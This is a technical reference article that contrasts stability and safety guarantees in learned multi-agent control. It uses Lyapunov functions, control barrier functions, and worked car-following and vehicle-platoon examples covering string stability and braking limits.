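# Stability guarantees and safety guarantees in learned multi-agent control

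## What a stability guarantee and a safety guarantee each say

A controller steers a physical system, such as a drone, a car or a power grid, by measuring its state and adjusting its inputs. A stability guarantee is a proof that the controlled system stays near a chosen state, or returns to it after a disturbance. A safety guarantee is a proof that the system never enters a forbidden set of states, such as those in which two drones overlap. Engineers have had ways to prove both for decades for a single machine with a hand-written controller. The proofs get harder when several machines, or agents, share a space and each runs a controller trained by machine learning.

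Any such proof involves two independent choices that are easy to confuse. The first is whether to prove stability or safety. The second is whether to use the states of all the agents at once or only what a single agent can measure.

### Agents, observations and the closed loop

A typical set-up comes from Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, a method for training swarms of drones to avoid collisions. Agent $i$ of $N$ has a state $x_i$, which might hold its position and velocity, and a control input $u_i$, such as the thrust of its motors. Its state changes according to

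$$\dot{x}_i = f_i(x_i) + g_i(x_i)\,u_i ,$$

where $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate of change, $f_i$ describes how the agent moves with no input, and $g_i$ describes how the input acts on it. Stack all the states into one long vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ and the result is the joint state. Eight drones with three position and three velocity coordinates each have a joint state of 48 numbers. Access to all of them is global information, which a real drone seldom has. What it has is a local observation $o_i$, usually its own state plus whatever lies within some sensing radius $R$.

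A policy is a function that turns observations into control inputs, $u_i = \pi_i(o_i)$. In a learned policy, an algorithm sets the parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, from data. The usual algorithm is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. A single observation can reveal little about the joint state, so Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines a local policy as a function of the agent's whole history of observations and actions. He warns that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. Such policies do simplify proofs, because a controller with memory adds that memory to the state that the proof has to analyze.

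Put the policies into the dynamics and no free input remains. What is left is the closed loop,

$$\dot{x} = f\big(x, \pi_1(o_1), \dots, \pi_N(o_N)\big),$$

in which the joint state determines every observation and so determines its own rate of change. In *Topology-Driven Anti-Entanglement Control for Soft Robots* (2026) every policy acts on the full joint state, so each $o_i$ is simply $x$. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, instead deploy one shared network that receives each robot's local observation. Both closed loops are systems on the joint state. One robot swerves because another came into range, a third swerves because the first did, and the whole motion is what a stability or safety proof has to cover, even if no agent can observe it.

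Learned controllers often get more information in training than they have when deployed. In centralised training with decentralised execution, learning uses the joint state, while each trained controller acts on its local observation. In the common form, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy is a distribution $\pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$ over actions given one agent's observation, and a critic, a second network that estimates future reward, takes the global state and every agent's action as input. The critic is not used at execution. Amato says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the scheme. For him, centralised training includes any use of information that the agents will lack when they act. In the method of Gadipudi and colleagues, the critics use the joint state, and so does a safety filter that corrects dangerous actions during training, but the deployed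 robot has only its own sensors.

Restricting agents to local observations can greatly increase the computation needed to find an optimal policy. Amato reports that, for finite problems, the worst-case computation is polynomial in the size of the problem when a single controller observes the full state, but essentially doubly exponential when each agent must act on its own history.

### Stability

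An equilibrium is a state where the closed loop has zero rate of change, so a system that starts there stays there. For a drone team, it might be the joint state in which every drone hovers at its goal. The usual convention is to shift the coordinates so that the equilibrium is at $x = 0$ and the length $\|x\|$ measures the deviation from it.

Tan and Platzer (2020), in *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, who check stability proofs by computer, start from the textbook definition. The equilibrium is stable, in the sense of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that

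$$\|x(0)\| < \delta \;\Longrightarrow\; \|x(t)\| < \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0 .$$

An equilibrium is stable if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that every trajectory starting within $\delta$ of the equilibrium stays within $\varepsilon$ of it. The equilibrium is attractive if there is some $\delta > 0$ such that every trajectory starting within $\delta$ converges to it. It is asymptotically stable if it is both stable and attractive.

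Asymptotic stability requires both stability and attractivity, because neither implies the other. A frictionless pendulum given a light push from its lowest point swings near that point forever, so the point is stable but not attractive. A point can also be attractive without being stable. Suppose an angle $\theta$ on a circular track obeys $\dot\theta = 1 - \cos\theta$, so it always moves forward except at $\theta = 0$, where it stops. Every trajectory converges to $0$, but one that starts slightly past $0$ first travels all the way around the circle. Starting within $\delta$ of $0$ therefore doesn't guarantee staying close to it, however small $\delta$ is.

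The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. For asymptotic stability, this region need only contain a ball around the equilibrium, however small. If the region is the whole state space, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. "Globally" refers to the starting states, not to the information available to the agents, so a team of agents with only local observations can be globally asymptotically stable.

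Nobody proves stability by solving the equations for every starting state. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function $V$, which behaves like an energy. It must satisfy

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \neq 0, \qquad \dot V(x) = \nabla V(x)^{\top} f_{\mathrm{cl}}(x) < 0 \ \text{ for } x \neq 0,$$

on some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where $f_{\mathrm{cl}}$ denotes the closed-loop dynamics. These conditions prove asymptotic stability, and the argument for the first half is short. Pick a small $\varepsilon$. On the sphere $\|x\| = \varepsilon$ the function $V$ has a smallest value $c$, which is positive. Because $V$ is continuous and zero at the origin, there is a smaller ball, of radius $\delta$, on which $V$ is below $c$ throughout. A trajectory that starts in this ball could reach the sphere only by raising $V$ to $c$, and $V$ cannot rise. That is exactly the $\delta$ that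 the definition demands.

The strict inequality does the work for convergence. Take the pendulum near its lowest point, with angle $\theta$, angular velocity $\omega$ and

$$\dot\theta = \omega, \qquad \dot\omega = -a\theta - b\omega ,$$

where $a > 0$ comes from gravity and the length of the rod and $b \ge 0$ is friction. With $V = \tfrac12(a\theta^2 + \omega^2)$ one gets $\dot V = -b\omega^2$. Without friction this is zero everywhere, which gives stability and no convergence. With friction it is still zero at the end of each swing, where $\omega = 0$ for an instant, so the strict condition fails even though the pendulum does come to rest. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, make the general point that $\dot V \le 0$ alone shows only that $V$ does not increase. To get convergence one adds an argument known as LaSalle's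 invariance principle, which here amounts to noticing that the pendulum cannot keep $\omega = 0$ unless it already hangs at the bottom.

A Lyapunov function $V$ proves nothing outside the region where its inequalities hold. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, therefore requires every stability claim to state its domain and its notion of convergence. With several agents, $V$ is also a single number for the whole team. If it is the sum of the squared distances to the goals, one agent may move away from its goal as long as the others more than make up for it. No term in that sum depends on the distance between agents, so agents in a stable team can still collide.

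### Safety

A safety constraint usually comes as a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative where the constraint holds. For two disc-shaped robots of radius $r$ at positions $p_i$ and $p_j$, Gadipudi and colleagues use

$$h_{ij}(x) = \|p_i - p_j\| - (2r + \rho),$$

the gap between the robots less a margin $\rho$. The safe set is $\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$. With several constraints it consists of the states where all of the functions are non-negative at once. (Some authors flip the sign. Kushwaha and Biron take $h \le 0$ as safe, and every inequality below then turns round.)

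*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as safe if the set $\mathcal{C}$ is forward invariant, meaning that every trajectory that starts in $\mathcal{C}$ stays in it. This is state-wise safety, in which the constraint holds at every state the system visits. Much of safe reinforcement learning requires less. Its usual formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, caps the expected total of some cost over a run. If a collision costs 1 and the cap is 0.1, a policy that collides in one run out of ten is within the limit. Chance constraints instead require the probability of staying safe throughout a run to be at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is a permitted failure rate, not a distance.

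A system that satisfies a constraint now may still violate it later. A robot one centimetre from a wall and moving fast towards it has not collided, but no input can stop it in time, so the set of collision-free states is not forward invariant. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019), in *Characterization of Safety and Conditional Invariance for Nonlinear Systems*, therefore define safety with two sets, the states where the system may start and the states it must never reach. In their example, $\dot x_1 = -10x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = x_1$, the system starts in the unit disc and the unsafe region is $x_2 > 2$. Trajectories can leave both the disc and the region $x_2 \le 2$, so neither set is forward invariant. The system is still safe, because $x_1^2/10 + x_2^2$ is constant along every trajectory, which keeps $|x_2|$ at or below 1 for any start in the disc. The proof uses a third set, an ellipse, that contains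 the starting states, avoids the unsafe region and is forward invariant. Much of the work in safety proofs is finding such a set.

Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a given $\mathcal{C}$ is forward invariant exactly when $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere on its boundary, where $h = 0$, provided that the gradient of $h$ does not vanish there. Without the gradient condition, a set can pass this test and still not be invariant. For example, suppose a point moves right at unit speed and the safe set $x \le 0$ is described by $h = -x^3$. At the boundary, $\dot h = -3x^2 = 0$, so the test passes, but the point leaves the safe set.

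A condition that applies only on the edge gives a controller no advance notice. Earlier barrier methods went to the other extreme and asked for $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere, under which two robots could never get any closer than they already are. The control barrier condition, in the form that Ames and colleagues use, lies between them:

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far inside the safe set $\alpha(h)$ is large and $h$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at $h = 0$ the condition is Nagumo's. Take $\alpha(h) = \alpha h$ with a constant of 1 per second. Robots with 2 metres to spare may close at 2 metres per second, and with 10 centimetres to spare at 10 centimetres per second. The inequality then says that $e^{\alpha t}h$ never decreases, since its derivative is $e^{\alpha t}(\dot h + \alpha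 h) \ge 0$, and hence

$$h(x(t)) \ge e^{-\alpha t}\, h(x(0)).$$

The margin can shrink towards zero forever without crossing it.

The word "control" refers to the input. For $h$ to be a control barrier function, every state must have some admissible input that satisfies the inequality, and motor limits or conflicting constraints can mean that no such input exists. Ames and colleagues report that if the safe set is compact and the same gradient proviso holds, $h$ meets this condition on the set whenever some controller keeps the set invariant.

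Digital controllers act in steps of length $\Delta t$, and the matching requirement, $h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \alpha\Delta t)\,h(x_t)$, caps the fraction of the margin that one step may use up. With $\alpha = 1$ per second and steps of 0.05 seconds, the cap is 5%. Gadipudi and colleagues also bound the effect of small violations of the barrier condition for robots whose velocity is the control input. If the policy never falls short of the condition by more than $\bar\nu$, then $h$ never drops below $-\bar\nu/\alpha$, however long the run. They include the margin $\rho$ in their barrier to absorb this drop.

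### What the two statements quantify over

Written in the same style as the definition of stability, forward invariance is

$$x(0) \in \mathcal{C} \;\Longrightarrow\; x(t) \in \mathcal{C} \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0 .$$

Tan and Platzer express stability in formal logic as a safety statement ("start in the $\delta$-ball, stay in the $\varepsilon$-ball") preceded by the quantifiers "for every $\varepsilon$ there is a $\delta$". Maghenem and Sanfelice note the same equivalence in terms of a sequence of shrinking sets. A stability proof therefore contains infinitely many safety statements, but they are about balls around the target. In a safety proof, the size of the drones and the position of the walls determine the constraint set. If some $\varepsilon$-ball fits inside the safe set, stability keeps the system safe when it starts close enough to the target. It doesn't guarantee safety from the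 other starts in $\mathcal{C}$, all of which forward invariance covers.

The two guarantees also treat time differently. Convergence concerns only the limit, whatever the agents did in the first hour, so no finite recording could refute a claim of convergence, whereas one frame showing a collision refutes a claim of safety. Computer scientists distinguish safety, which means that bad things do not happen, from liveness, which means that good things eventually do. Ames and colleagues trace this distinction to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness, and they class asymptotic stability as liveness and invariance as safety. This is a useful first approximation, though the liveness label fits only the attractivity part of asymptotic stability.

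Liveness can also be much weaker than asymptotic stability. Zhang and colleagues require their controller to be safe at all $t \ge 0$ and define liveness as $\inf_{t \ge 0}\|p_i(t) - p_i^g\| = 0$, where $p_i^g$ is the goal of agent $i$. A drone that flies through its goal and keeps going meets this liveness requirement. Safety alone requires no progress, so a team that stands still in a safe state forever satisfies it.

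A certificate is a function whose inequalities prove such a property, and the certificates for stability and safety differ as the properties do. A Lyapunov function $V$ can guarantee safety if one chooses a level $c$ such that the set $\{V \le c\}$ lies inside the safe set $\mathcal{C}$, but Ames and colleagues call this overly restrictive because it also makes every smaller level set invariant. Once a system has come down to $V = 1$, it can never go back up to $V = 2$, even where both are safe. A barrier function $h$ leaves the agents free to approach each other, separate and approach again. The barrier condition also has a stabilising effect. Outside the safe set $h$ is negative, so $-\alpha(h)$ is positive and $h$ has to rise, which drives a system that noise has pushed out back towards $\mathcal{C}$. This makes the safe set asymptotically stable, but it does not bring any agent to its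 goal. Controllers that must guarantee both stability and safety therefore tend to use a certificate for each.

Both definitions concern trajectories of the joint state, regardless of what the agents observe. The available information matters only when someone has to choose the inputs or check the inequalities.

### Stability of the training process

Machine learning researchers also use "stability" to describe the learning process. *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, 2008) names the stability of the agents' learning dynamics as one of the two main goals of multi-agent learning, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) says that centralised critics help to "stabilize learning". Stability in this sense concerns how the policy changes from one training update to the next, whereas closed-loop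 stability concerns how the state changes under a fixed policy.

Convergence in training and stability of the closed loop do not imply each other. Training can converge to a policy that makes the drones oscillate, and a run whose parameters never settle may pass through a policy with a stable closed loop. The two are easy to confuse because both are called stability, and both can be described as "local" or "global". *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies settings where the environment reacts to the deployed policy. It proves that one online algorithm converges to local stability and that another attains global stability only up to an error that does not vanish. Both results describe what a learning algorithm arrives at, and they imply nothing about whether a physical system returns to an equilibrium.

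Safe behaviour during training does not ensure safe behaviour in deployment. Gadipudi and colleagues trained a policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used a safety filter to replace dangerous actions before the robots executed them. Removing the filter at deployment changed the closed loop, and the same policy collided in 98% of episodes.

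## How a stable system can break a safety constraint

Asymptotic stability lets a trajectory move away from the equilibrium before it converges. If a forbidden state lies on that detour, the system can enter it and still satisfy every line of the definition. Two cars on a straight road are enough to show this, and their equations are simple enough to solve exactly. (Worked numbers below that carry no author's name are this reference's own calculations.)

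### Two cars on a straight road

A leader drives at constant speed, and a follower tries to keep a gap of $s^*$ metres between its front bumper and the leader's rear one. Let $e$ be the actual gap minus $s^*$, and let $w$ be the leader's speed minus the follower's, so that $w$ is negative while the follower closes in. A radar on the follower measures both. The follower accelerates at $e + 2w$ metres per second squared, which gives the closed loop

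$$\dot e = w, \qquad \dot w = -e - 2w .$$

Both eigenvalues are $-1$, so the equilibrium $e = w = 0$ is globally asymptotically stable. The loop is critically damped, so a follower that starts more than $s^*$ behind the leader, at the leader's speed, approaches that spacing without ever coming closer.

Now start the follower at exactly the right gap but 6 m/s too fast. The solution is

$$e(t) = -6t\,\exp(-t),$$

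which falls to $-2.21$ m after 1 second and then returns to zero. If $s^* = 5$ m, the gap shrinks to 2.79 m and recovers. If $s^* = 2$ m, the gap reaches zero after about 0.62 seconds, with the follower still closing at 1.2 m/s. On paper the second car then passes through the first, backs out and settles 2 m behind it.

The safe design and the colliding one differ only in $s^*$, which drops out of the equations when we shift the coordinates to put the equilibrium at zero. Both designs therefore have the same equations in $e$ and $w$, and the same stability proof. We can't determine from those equations alone which design is safe.

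The exact solution gives the true limit on the initial closing speed. From $e = 0$, the gap shrinks by at most about 0.37 seconds times that speed, so a follower with $s^* = 2$ m avoids a collision if it starts no more than 5.44 m/s faster than the leader. Few systems of interest have a solution that can be written down, so for the rest a certificate is needed to establish a safe limit.

### When a Lyapunov function does give safety

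A Lyapunov function for the two cars is

$$V = 1.5e^2 + ew + 0.5w^2, \qquad \dot V = -e^2 - w^2 .$$

$V$ decreases at every state except the equilibrium, including states where the cars have room between them. It also decreases along the trajectory that ends in the crash, from 18 at the start to about 9.2 at impact. *On forward invariance in Lyapunov stability theorem for local stability* (2020) discusses the general problem. A function can decrease throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium while trajectories leave that neighbourhood, and the remedy is to find a smaller neighbourhood that is forward invariant.

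The sublevel sets of $V$, on which $V < c$ for some level $c$, are such neighbourhoods because $V$ cannot rise, and every start in a sublevel set that lies inside the safe set is safe. What remains is to pick the largest $c$ that works, which is the smallest value of $V$ on the boundary of the safe set. Here the boundary is the line $e = -s^*$, on which

$$V = 1.5\,s^{*2} - s^* w + 0.5\,w^2 .$$

This is smallest at $w = s^*$, where it equals $s^{*2}$. So a follower that starts with $V < s^{*2}$ never hits the leader.

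For $s^* = 5$ m and a correct initial gap, this certifies closing speeds up to 7.07 m/s, which covers the 6 m/s start. For $s^* = 2$ m it certifies only 2.83 m/s, about half of the true limit of 5.44 m/s. Some of the shortfall comes from the choice of $V$. The best quadratic function for this purpose, $1.25e^2 + 0.5ew + 0.25w^2$, raises the certified speed to 4 m/s. Its derivative, $-\tfrac12(e-w)^2$, is zero at some states, which would matter for convergence but not for invariance.

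The shape of the certified set is a more basic problem. The sublevel sets of a quadratic $V$ are ellipses centred on the equilibrium, so they extend equally far towards large and small gaps, although only small gaps are dangerous. With the original $V$ and $s^* = 2$ m, a follower that matches the leader's speed but is 2 m too far back has $V = 6$, which puts it outside the certified set $V < 4$ even though it is in no danger.

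A barrier certificate can follow the constraint instead. Take the gap itself, $h_1 = e + s^*$, and add a second function $h_2 = w + e + s^*$. Where both are non-negative,

$$\dot h_1 = w = h_2 - h_1 \ge -h_1, \qquad \dot h_2 = -e - w = s^* - h_2 \ge -h_2 ,$$

so each function satisfies the barrier condition with a rate of 1 per second, and the set where both are non-negative is forward invariant. This set has no upper limit on the gap. But from $e = 0$ it admits closing speeds only up to $s^*$, or 2 m/s for the 2 m design, which is less than the Lyapunov set does. The table compares four starting states for $s^* = 2$ m.

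| Start: gap error, relative speed | In the set $V < 4$? | In the barrier set? | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m, −2.5 m/s | Yes | No | 1.08 m |
| 3 m, 0 m/s | No | Yes | Falls towards 2 m |
| 0 m, −5 m/s | No | No | 0.16 m |
| 0 m, −6 m/s | No | No | Collision |

Neither set contains the other, and the third start is safe even though it is in neither. A start outside a certified set may therefore still be safe, but that set's certificate does not prove it. The union of two forward invariant sets is also forward invariant, so a designer with both certificates can use whichever one covers the current state.

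### Is stability a stricter kind of safety?

The 2 m design is stable but still crashes, so a stability proof does not always prove safety. This is a counterexample to the statement in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) that "stability can be thought of as a more restrictive treatment of safety", if that statement is meant to hold in general.

The remark makes more sense in context. Jin and colleagues were describing earlier learning methods that trained a policy together with a Lyapunov function $V$ and then treated the region of attraction as the safe region. These methods define safety through $V$. Stability is then the stronger property, because it requires the state to converge as well as stay in a sublevel set. But for collisions, the length of the cars determines the forbidden set before anyone chooses $V$, and a stable closed loop may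 or may not enter it.

The paper's own experiments support this reading better than the sentence does. In one, a policy had to bring a pendulum's state, meaning its angle and angular velocity, to the origin from anywhere within a distance of 2, without entering a ring between distances 2.5 and 3. Trained with only a Lyapunov-like certificate, the policy converged to the origin but swung out into the ring on the way. In another, a policy trained the same way controlled a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole. All five plotted trajectories converged, but four crossed the unsafe region. For policies also trained with a barrier function, the plotted trajectories converged without entering the unsafe region.

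The paper also argues that an optimal policy is stable, because its value function can serve as a Lyapunov function, and that stability is a restrictive form of safety. The second claim fails when the forbidden set is fixed in advance, so this argument does not guarantee that a policy optimal for some reward is safe. The paper's converse point, that a safe policy need not be stable, is correct.

### Unsafe targets, disturbances and weak brakes

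The two-car crash was a transient overshoot on the way to a safe equilibrium. A stable system can also converge to an unsafe equilibrium, in which case faster convergence only makes it violate the constraint sooner. For example, researchers often measure the spacing in vehicle platoons from the back of one vehicle to the back of the next. With cars 5 m long, a controller that regulates this distance to 4 m can be globally asymptotically stable, and then every trajectory ends in a collision. The same happens when a planner gives two drones goals closer together than their diameter, or in a rendezvous task, where all agents converge to one point.

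A disturbance can also make a stable system violate a safety constraint. The stability proof for the two cars assumed that the leader drives at constant speed. If the follower is in equilibrium and the leader begins to brake steadily at 3 m/s², the gap error moves toward $-3$ m instead of zero. With $s^* = 2$ m, the cars touch after 2.3 seconds if the braking lasts that long.

This loop satisfies input-to-state stability (ISS), which means that its deviation stays below the sum of a decaying term and a term that grows with the external disturbance. If the loop starts at equilibrium, the size of $e$ in metres never exceeds the leader's largest acceleration or deceleration in m/s². A designer who knows that no leader brakes harder than 8 m/s² can therefore rule out collisions from that start by choosing $s^*$ above 8 m. A stability bound of this kind can guarantee safety when the designer knows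 both the size of the disturbance and the distance to the constraint.

The analysis so far assumes that the follower can brake as hard as its controller commands. In the first example, the controller commands 12 m/s² of braking at time zero, more than ordinary tyres can deliver. If a slippery road limits braking to 3 m/s², removing a 6 m/s speed difference takes $6^2/(2\cdot 3) = 6$ m. The follower then hits the leader after about 1.2 seconds, even with $s^* = 5$ m.

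It would be natural to blame a stability proof that ignored the cap. Yet the capped loop is still globally asymptotically stable. Write $\mathrm{sat}$ for the function that applies the cap. Then

$$V_{\mathrm{sat}} = \int_0^{\,e+2w} \mathrm{sat}(y)\,dy + \tfrac12 w^2, \qquad \dot V_{\mathrm{sat}} = -2\,\mathrm{sat}(e+2w)^2 ,$$

and LaSalle's principle supplies the convergence. A correct stability proof with the brakes included leaves the crash exactly where it was. The limit has to enter a safety proof.

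### String stability

A platoon is a chain of vehicles in which each one follows the one ahead. If every follower uses the two-car controller, the platoon stays stable as followers are added, but oscillations in speed can grow along the chain. When the leader's speed oscillates at 0.71 radians per second, a period of about 9 seconds, the amplitude increases by 15% from each vehicle to the next. By the tenth follower, it is 4.2 times the leader's.

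String stability means that disturbances do not grow as they pass from one vehicle to the next along a chain. For linear vehicles, let $G(s)$ be the transfer function from one vehicle's speed to its follower's speed. Then $|G(j\omega)|$ is the factor by which an oscillation of frequency $\omega$ grows or shrinks between the two. Pandey, Basu Roy and Baldi (2025), in *Adaptive Control of Heterogeneous Platoons with Guaranteed Collision Avoidance*, use the common definition $|G(j\omega)| \le 1$ at every frequency. This $L^2$ version bounds the disturbance's energy, which is the integral of its square over time, while the $L^\infty$ version bounds its peak.

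The usual cure for growing oscillations is to let the desired gap increase with speed. Under a constant-time-headway policy, vehicle $i$ aims for a spacing of $r + h v_i$, where $v_i$ is its speed, $r$ the standstill spacing and $h$ the headway in seconds. Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis (2026), in *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees*, analyse the standard linear controller for this policy,

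$$\dot v_i = k_p\,(s_i - r - h v_i) + k_v\,(v_{i-1} - v_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the back-to-back distance to the vehicle ahead. Each controller acts on a local observation, namely its own speed and the distance and speed of one neighbour. The stability claim concerns the joint state: for a leader at constant speed, the platoon's equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable whenever both gains are positive.

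String stability takes more. For this controller

$$G(s) = \frac{k_v s + k_p}{s^2 + (h k_p + k_v)\,s + k_p},$$

and writing out $|G(j\omega)|^2 \le 1$ leaves $\omega^2 + k_p\,(h^2k_p + 2hk_v - 2) \ge 0$. That holds at every frequency exactly when

$$h^2 k_p + 2 h k_v \ge 2 ,$$

which is the necessary and sufficient $L^2$ condition that Theodosis and colleagues give. With $h = 0$ no choice of gains can satisfy it, which is why the two-car controller, with its constant gap, amplifies. For the peak version they give the sufficient condition

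$$(h k_p + k_v)^2 \ge 4 k_p .$$

This inequality makes the two poles of $G$ real, but it does not by itself prevent $G$ from enlarging a peak. With $h = 1$, $k_p = 0.4$ and $k_v = 0.9$, the inequality holds, yet $G$ can enlarge a peak by about 1%. This small enlargement does not undermine the paper's main result.

### From string stability to collision avoidance

String stability is defined by comparing one vehicle's disturbance with the next one's. The definition does not include the distance between vehicles, so a platoon can damp every oscillation and still have started with its vehicles too close together to stop without colliding. Karafyllis, Theodosis and Papageorgiou (2020) therefore list safe operation, stability and string stability as separate requirements on a cruise controller in *Nonlinear Adaptive Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons*. They define safe operation as no collisions,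 no negative speeds and no speeds above the limit.

For the linear controller, Theodosis and colleagues prove safety with a forward invariant set. It contains the joint states in which every vehicle has

$$v_i \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad s_i \ge r + c\,v_i ,$$

for a constant $c$ that depends on the gains. A suitable $c$ exists if $h k_v \ge 1$. The leader may do anything continuous, provided it never reverses. Since $r$ exceeds the length of a vehicle, no state in the set is a collision. Their proof adds up the squares of all violations of these inequalities, shows that the sum can grow at most in proportion to itself, and concludes that a sum that starts at zero stays at zero.

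The safety condition $h k_v \ge 1$ implies both string stability conditions, so in this case safety restricts the gains more than string stability does. The first condition holds because $h^2k_p + 2hk_v \ge h^2 k_p + 2 > 2$. The second holds because the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives $hk_p + k_v \ge 2\sqrt{hk_pk_v} \ge 2\sqrt{k_p}$.

Pandey and colleagues use external positivity, which helps to explain why. A linear system is externally positive if a non-negative input always produces a non-negative output, which is the case exactly when its response to a brief impulse is never negative. Let the input be the speed of the vehicle ahead, and the output the amount by which the gap exceeds $r$. External positivity then means that as long as the vehicle ahead doesn't reverse, a follower that starts from rest at distance $r$ never comes closer than $r$. Splitting the transfer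 functions into partial fractions shows that $h k_v \ge 1$ makes both this system and $G$ externally positive. The impulse response of $G$ integrates to 1, so if it is never negative, $G$ cannot enlarge a peak. The small exception to the $L^\infty$ condition therefore cannot occur when the safety condition holds.

String stability does not imply safety. Theodosis and colleagues give a counterexample with gains $h = 1$, $k_p = 2$ and $k_v = 0.1$. These gains satisfy the $L^2$ condition, since $2 + 0.2 \ge 2$, but violate the safety condition $hk_v \ge 1$, since $hk_v = 0.1$. They do not satisfy the sufficient $L^\infty$ condition, because $2.1^2 = 4.41$ is less than 8, so the example shows only that $L^2$ string stability does not imply safety. Raising $k_p$ to 4 makes the $L^\infty$ condition hold too ($16.81 \ge 16$), and the impulse response of $G$ stays non-negative, but $hk_v$ is still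 0.1, so the safety condition still fails.

Violating a sufficient condition for safety doesn't prove that anything will crash. It is easy to compute what these gains do in one harsh case. Let the first follower travel at 20 m/s in equilibrium, 20 m beyond the standstill spacing, and let the leader stop instantly. With $z = s_1 - r$ the motion obeys

$$\ddot z + 2.1\,\dot z + 2z = 0, \qquad z(0) = 20, \quad \dot z(0) = -20 .$$

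After 2.5 seconds the gap falls to about 0.98 m below the standstill spacing $r$, and then the follower rolls backwards. The cars would collide if $r$ exceeded the length of a vehicle by less than this shortfall. In the simulations by Theodosis and colleagues, the difference is 5.5 m in most cases and 1.5 m in one, so the cars would not collide with either value. With $k_p = 4$, the gap never falls below $r$ in this test, although that design violates the safety condition just as badly.

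Vehicles in a platoon can still collide when the gains meet the safety condition, if they start too close together for their speed. Karafyllis and colleagues simulated five followers, each 5 m long, under a version of the same linear controller. In the notation above, they used $h = 1$, $k_v = 1$ and $k_p = 0.2$, so the platoon meets the safety condition exactly and is string stable. The followers started at 30 m/s behind a leader that was slowing from 10 m/s to 1 m/s, with initial spacings of 25 m for the first follower and 15 m for the rest. The first two followers collided. To start inside the invariant set of Theodosis and colleagues, the followers would have needed a spacing of $r + v_i = 63$ m at that speed.

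In another run, all the vehicles started 68 m apart at 27 m/s. The invariant set requires 58 m at that speed, so the proof rules out collisions and negative speeds. The followers still broke the speed limit of 30.1 m/s as they closed up, because an invariant set guarantees only the constraints included in it, and this one has no upper bound on speed.

To add the speed limit, Theodosis and colleagues multiply the spacing term of the controller by a factor that vanishes at zero speed and at the limit. This keeps every follower's speed between zero and the limit, and makes the set $s_i > \ell_i + h v_i$ forward invariant, where $\ell_i$ is the length of the vehicle. They prove string stability for the nonlinear controller without linearising it. However, the controller loses some asymptotic stability. When the leader stops, the followers come to rest at distances that depend on where they started,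 because the factor removes the spacing term that would correct them at zero speed.

When vehicles have unknown engines, an adaptive controller can steer the actual platoon towards a simulated reference platoon that is stable, string stable and free of collisions. Pandey and colleagues point out that the actual platoon acquires those properties only asymptotically, so it can crash while it is still converging. They use a Lyapunov function that goes to infinity as the tracking error approaches a bound chosen by the designer. This keeps the error below the bound at all times, and a large enough standstill distance then keeps the error from causing a collision.

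### Adding the limits of the brakes

The results for the linear controller assume that the car achieves whatever acceleration the controller requests. In the instant-stop calculation, the follower's braking peaks at about 12.6 m/s². A car that can brake at no more than 8 m/s² needs at least 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it has 20 m plus 1.5 m to spare, it crashes under any controller. Bounding the acceleration is not enough if the bound is higher than the car can achieve. Theodosis and colleagues give a worst-case bound for the nonlinear controller that works out at about 28 m/s² for the gains in their first platoon simulation, although they describe such estimates as conservative.

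*Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger, 2026) accounts for input limits in its safety proof. The vehicles differ in mass, brakes and engines, and drive on slopes against drag and unknown disturbances. Each vehicle's controller uses only the vehicle's own speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the relative speed between the two. The design also needs worst-case bounds for the whole platoon, such as the weakest brakes and the steepest slope.

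The required gap includes a braking-distance term. When follower $i$ is faster than the vehicle ahead, this term is approximately

$$\frac{v_i^2 - v_{i-1}^2}{2g\,(\underline c_d - \varpi)} ,$$

where $g$ is gravitational acceleration, $\underline c_d$ the weakest guaranteed braking force in the platoon as a fraction of a vehicle's weight, and $\varpi$ the worst combined effect of slope and disturbance in the same units. With the settings of their first simulation, a follower at 20 m/s behind a vehicle at 10 m/s would need nearly 20 m for this term alone. On top of it come a headway term and a term that grows without bound near a chosen maximum speed.

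The controller keeps the spacing error inside a funnel, a band with an upper and a lower boundary. At the upper boundary, the vehicle is too close. As the error approaches this boundary, the controller applies full braking, and the proof shows that even at their weakest, the brakes are strong enough to bring the error back down. Near the lower boundary, the vehicle has fallen behind, and its engine may be too weak for it to catch up. In that case, the controller widens the funnel on that side and narrows it again later. It never widens the upper side to compensate for insufficient braking, because that would let the vehicle get unsafely close.

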